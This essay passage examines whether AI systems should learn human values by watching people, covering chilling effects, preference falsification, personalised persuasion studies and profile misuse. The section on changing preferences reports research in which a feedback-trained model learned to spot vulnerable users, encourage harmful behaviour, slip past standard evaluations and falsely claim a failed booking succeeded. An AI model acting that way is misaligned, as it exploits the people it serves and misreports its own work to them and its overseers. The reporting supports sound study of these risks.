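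Other evidence is mixed. Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leaks, but the researcher Sören Preibusch found that changes in people's use of privacy tools faded quickly. In a survey, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid the topics of the 48 articles if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint. Some people seem to change their behaviour, but it is unclear how many or for how long.

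Even a modest effect would mislead an AI that learns values from behaviour. Suppose 10% of users would ask a chatbot about abortion, but a quarter of them decide not to when they learn that it keeps profiles. The developer sees 7.5%, and collecting more data won't correct the error. The correction for randomised response won't work either, because nobody knows how often nervous people stay silent.

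The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can hide the views of an entire society. Suppose 100 people all privately oppose a rule. One will object whatever the others do, another will object once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. All 100 end up objecting. If the second person instead waits for two objections, only the first person ever speaks, although everyone still opposes the rule. An AI that learned from public behaviour would infer in the first case that everybody opposed the rule and in the second that 99% accepted it.

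Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them. Surveillance can make people wait until more others have spoken before they speak themselves. The effect should be greatest for people with unpopular views, because those who agree with the majority have little to hide. Observed behaviour would then make the majority look larger than it is.

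Secret surveillance would avoid this distortion only while people didn't know about it, and the NSA's secret programmes eventually leaked. A company that relied on secrecy would also have to deceive its users indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with doing what they want.

People also give flattering answers in surveys, as defenders of observation can point out, but a survey can reduce the pressure to do so by keeping answers anonymous or flipping some at random. The distortion argument therefore undermines the idea that behaviour is more honest than words. It shows that surveillance can cause misalignment by giving an AI false beliefs about people's values, but not that surveillance would be misaligned if those beliefs were true.

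### Changing what people want

An AI trained to satisfy people can do so by giving them what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one it shows him at −100. But the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. Ten conspiracy theories therefore score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while leaving Bob alone scores 0, so an AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

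Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it could also stop people from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot trained on what its user wanted at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either can reward influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

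None of this requires surveillance, because the AI needs to know only that people like Bob can be converted. More knowledge would help it identify who is easy to change and what works on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, saw this happen in simulations. They trained the open model Llama-3-8B to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character and to encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

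Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% of such users. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases but backfired in others. In one simulation, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded when trained on unfiltered data, but learned to talk people out of booking when the data was filtered.

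The users in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. They do suggest that, as a safeguard, a developer could train on paid annotators' judgements and keep personal information out of the process that rewards the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses.

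### Experiments on personalised persuasion

If knowing people makes it much easier to change their minds, personalised messages should be much more persuasive than generic ones. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that they are, citing a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 using personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters who had none. But this comparison combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with an AI.

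Larger experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Some methods gave the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others added nine facts such as age and party. Personal information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never by more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive, added 2.29 points and required no information about the user. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

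Personal information can even be counterproductive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario. Among 407 participants, the most persuasive version was neutral in tone and not adapted to the user. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tailored charity appeals to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring helped in an experiment with 642 people. In another, with 658, the only clear effect was that appeals tailored to someone unlike the reader did worse.

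In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had the results of a long questionnaire, and some had neither. After the first day, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. In a later, separate task, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details they disclosed also grew faster from day to day, so a chatbot's memory may lead people to give it more personal information over time.

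Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, found the largest effect, using information that people didn't choose to give. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size. Participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others. But only 24 people took part, and the chatbot with the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, which may explain some of the difference.

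In all these experiments, the researchers made sure people received the persuasive messages. In ordinary use, a chatbot needs a chance to raise the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. They asked participants who already used another AI to bring a document from it describing their preferences. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

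The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Opinions on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The chatbot never found an opportunity to mention basic income to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. The study tested only one issue, and the chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation, so a more aggressive system might have a larger effect.

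On current evidence, a profile adds little to an AI's power to persuade the average person. But averages can hide the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues describe. An average gain of 0.43 points could come from a gain of 21.5 points among 2% of people and none among the rest. To detect this, experimenters would have to identify the people easiest to influence and report results for them separately.

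### Who holds the profiles

Even an AI that never manipulates anyone could give its owner a great deal of power. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of why people worry that whoever controls a chatbot could steer its users' beliefs. Their results suggest that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and users could then notice and leave.

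Profiles give their holder power in other ways, including blackmail, refusing people services and picking out opponents. In the example of 100 people who oppose a rule, everyone speaks up only because one person is willing to go first. A government that had only the total number of opponents would know that the rule was unpopular, but not whom to threaten. With named profiles, it could find the person willing to go first, and silencing that person would keep all 100 quiet.

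This is misuse, because it depends on what the owner wants. An AI aligned with the public might refuse to help, but the owner could copy the profiles into one that would help. The company's good intentions also offer weak protection over time, because thieves can steal the profiles, another company can buy them, and a new government can demand them.

Defenders of profiling can reply that hospitals, banks and tax offices also hold sensitive records, which societies protect with laws, audits and access controls rather than ban. These safeguards could also reduce the danger from AI profiles. But a hospital needs records to treat its patients, while a developer can choose a fair default without profiling anybody. The power argument is strongest against keeping profiles the AI doesn't need.

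### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made one of the strongest cases for watching everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if scientists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, so only near-total surveillance would be enough.

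Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour, with intimate images blurred automatically. He stops short of recommending such a system and warns that it could help a tyranny last. But if the system were needed to prevent a real threat to people's lives, and most people would rather be watched than die, an AI that refused to take part could be misaligned with what they want.

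However, a system built to catch people making weapons only has to recognise a few dangerous acts. It doesn't need to record who prefers spiritual replies or how each person feels about abortion, and it could delete everything that raised no alarm. So even if Bostrom's argument is right, it doesn't justify using the same cameras to learn people's values.

### Harm from knowing too little

An AI can also fail people through ignorance, for example by recommending a high-protein diet to someone with kidney disease. It can often avoid such mistakes by asking, but asking works less well when people want to hide the problem, as when someone planning suicide asks a question that seems innocent. An AI that had followed the person's conversations for weeks might notice a pattern that a single message wouldn't show. This is a drawback of privacy, and an AI that ignored it would also be failing to serve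 people.

But a chatbot can use the same signs to identify people who need protection and people it can exploit. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model needed to recognise vulnerable users before it could target them. Whether this knowledge helps or harms people depends on what training rewards, which users can't see. A setting could, for example, let them choose whether the chatbot watches for signs of a crisis. Someone who had been suicidal might want to switch it on, and with their real consent the monitoring would no longer be surveillance-based value learning.

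### Machine reading that no human sees

Some defenders of large-scale data collection argue that no one loses privacy until a person looks at the data. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2005 that a computer sifting through communications doesn't invade privacy, because it isn't a sentient being. He added that the sifting protects people because it keeps most of their data from being read by a human. If a machine reads a million diaries and reports only totals, the writers are spared gossip and much of the embarrassment that a human reader would cause.

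Having a machine read people's data instead of a human doesn't remove all the harms of surveillance. People who know that a machine is reading may still avoid certain subjects, because they can't be sure that no human will ever look. If the machine keeps what it reads, its owner can look later. Deleting the data once the machine has calculated the totals would prevent that, though users would have to trust the owner to do it.

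A machine can also act on personal data without showing it to anyone, as the chatbot in Wei and colleagues' experiment could with heart-rate data. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points. The conversations after this disclosure always came second, so tiredness or familiarity may explain some of the change. There was no clear sign that participants' opinions became harder to change, so telling them about the sensing may have affected how they judged the chatbot without protecting them from its influence.
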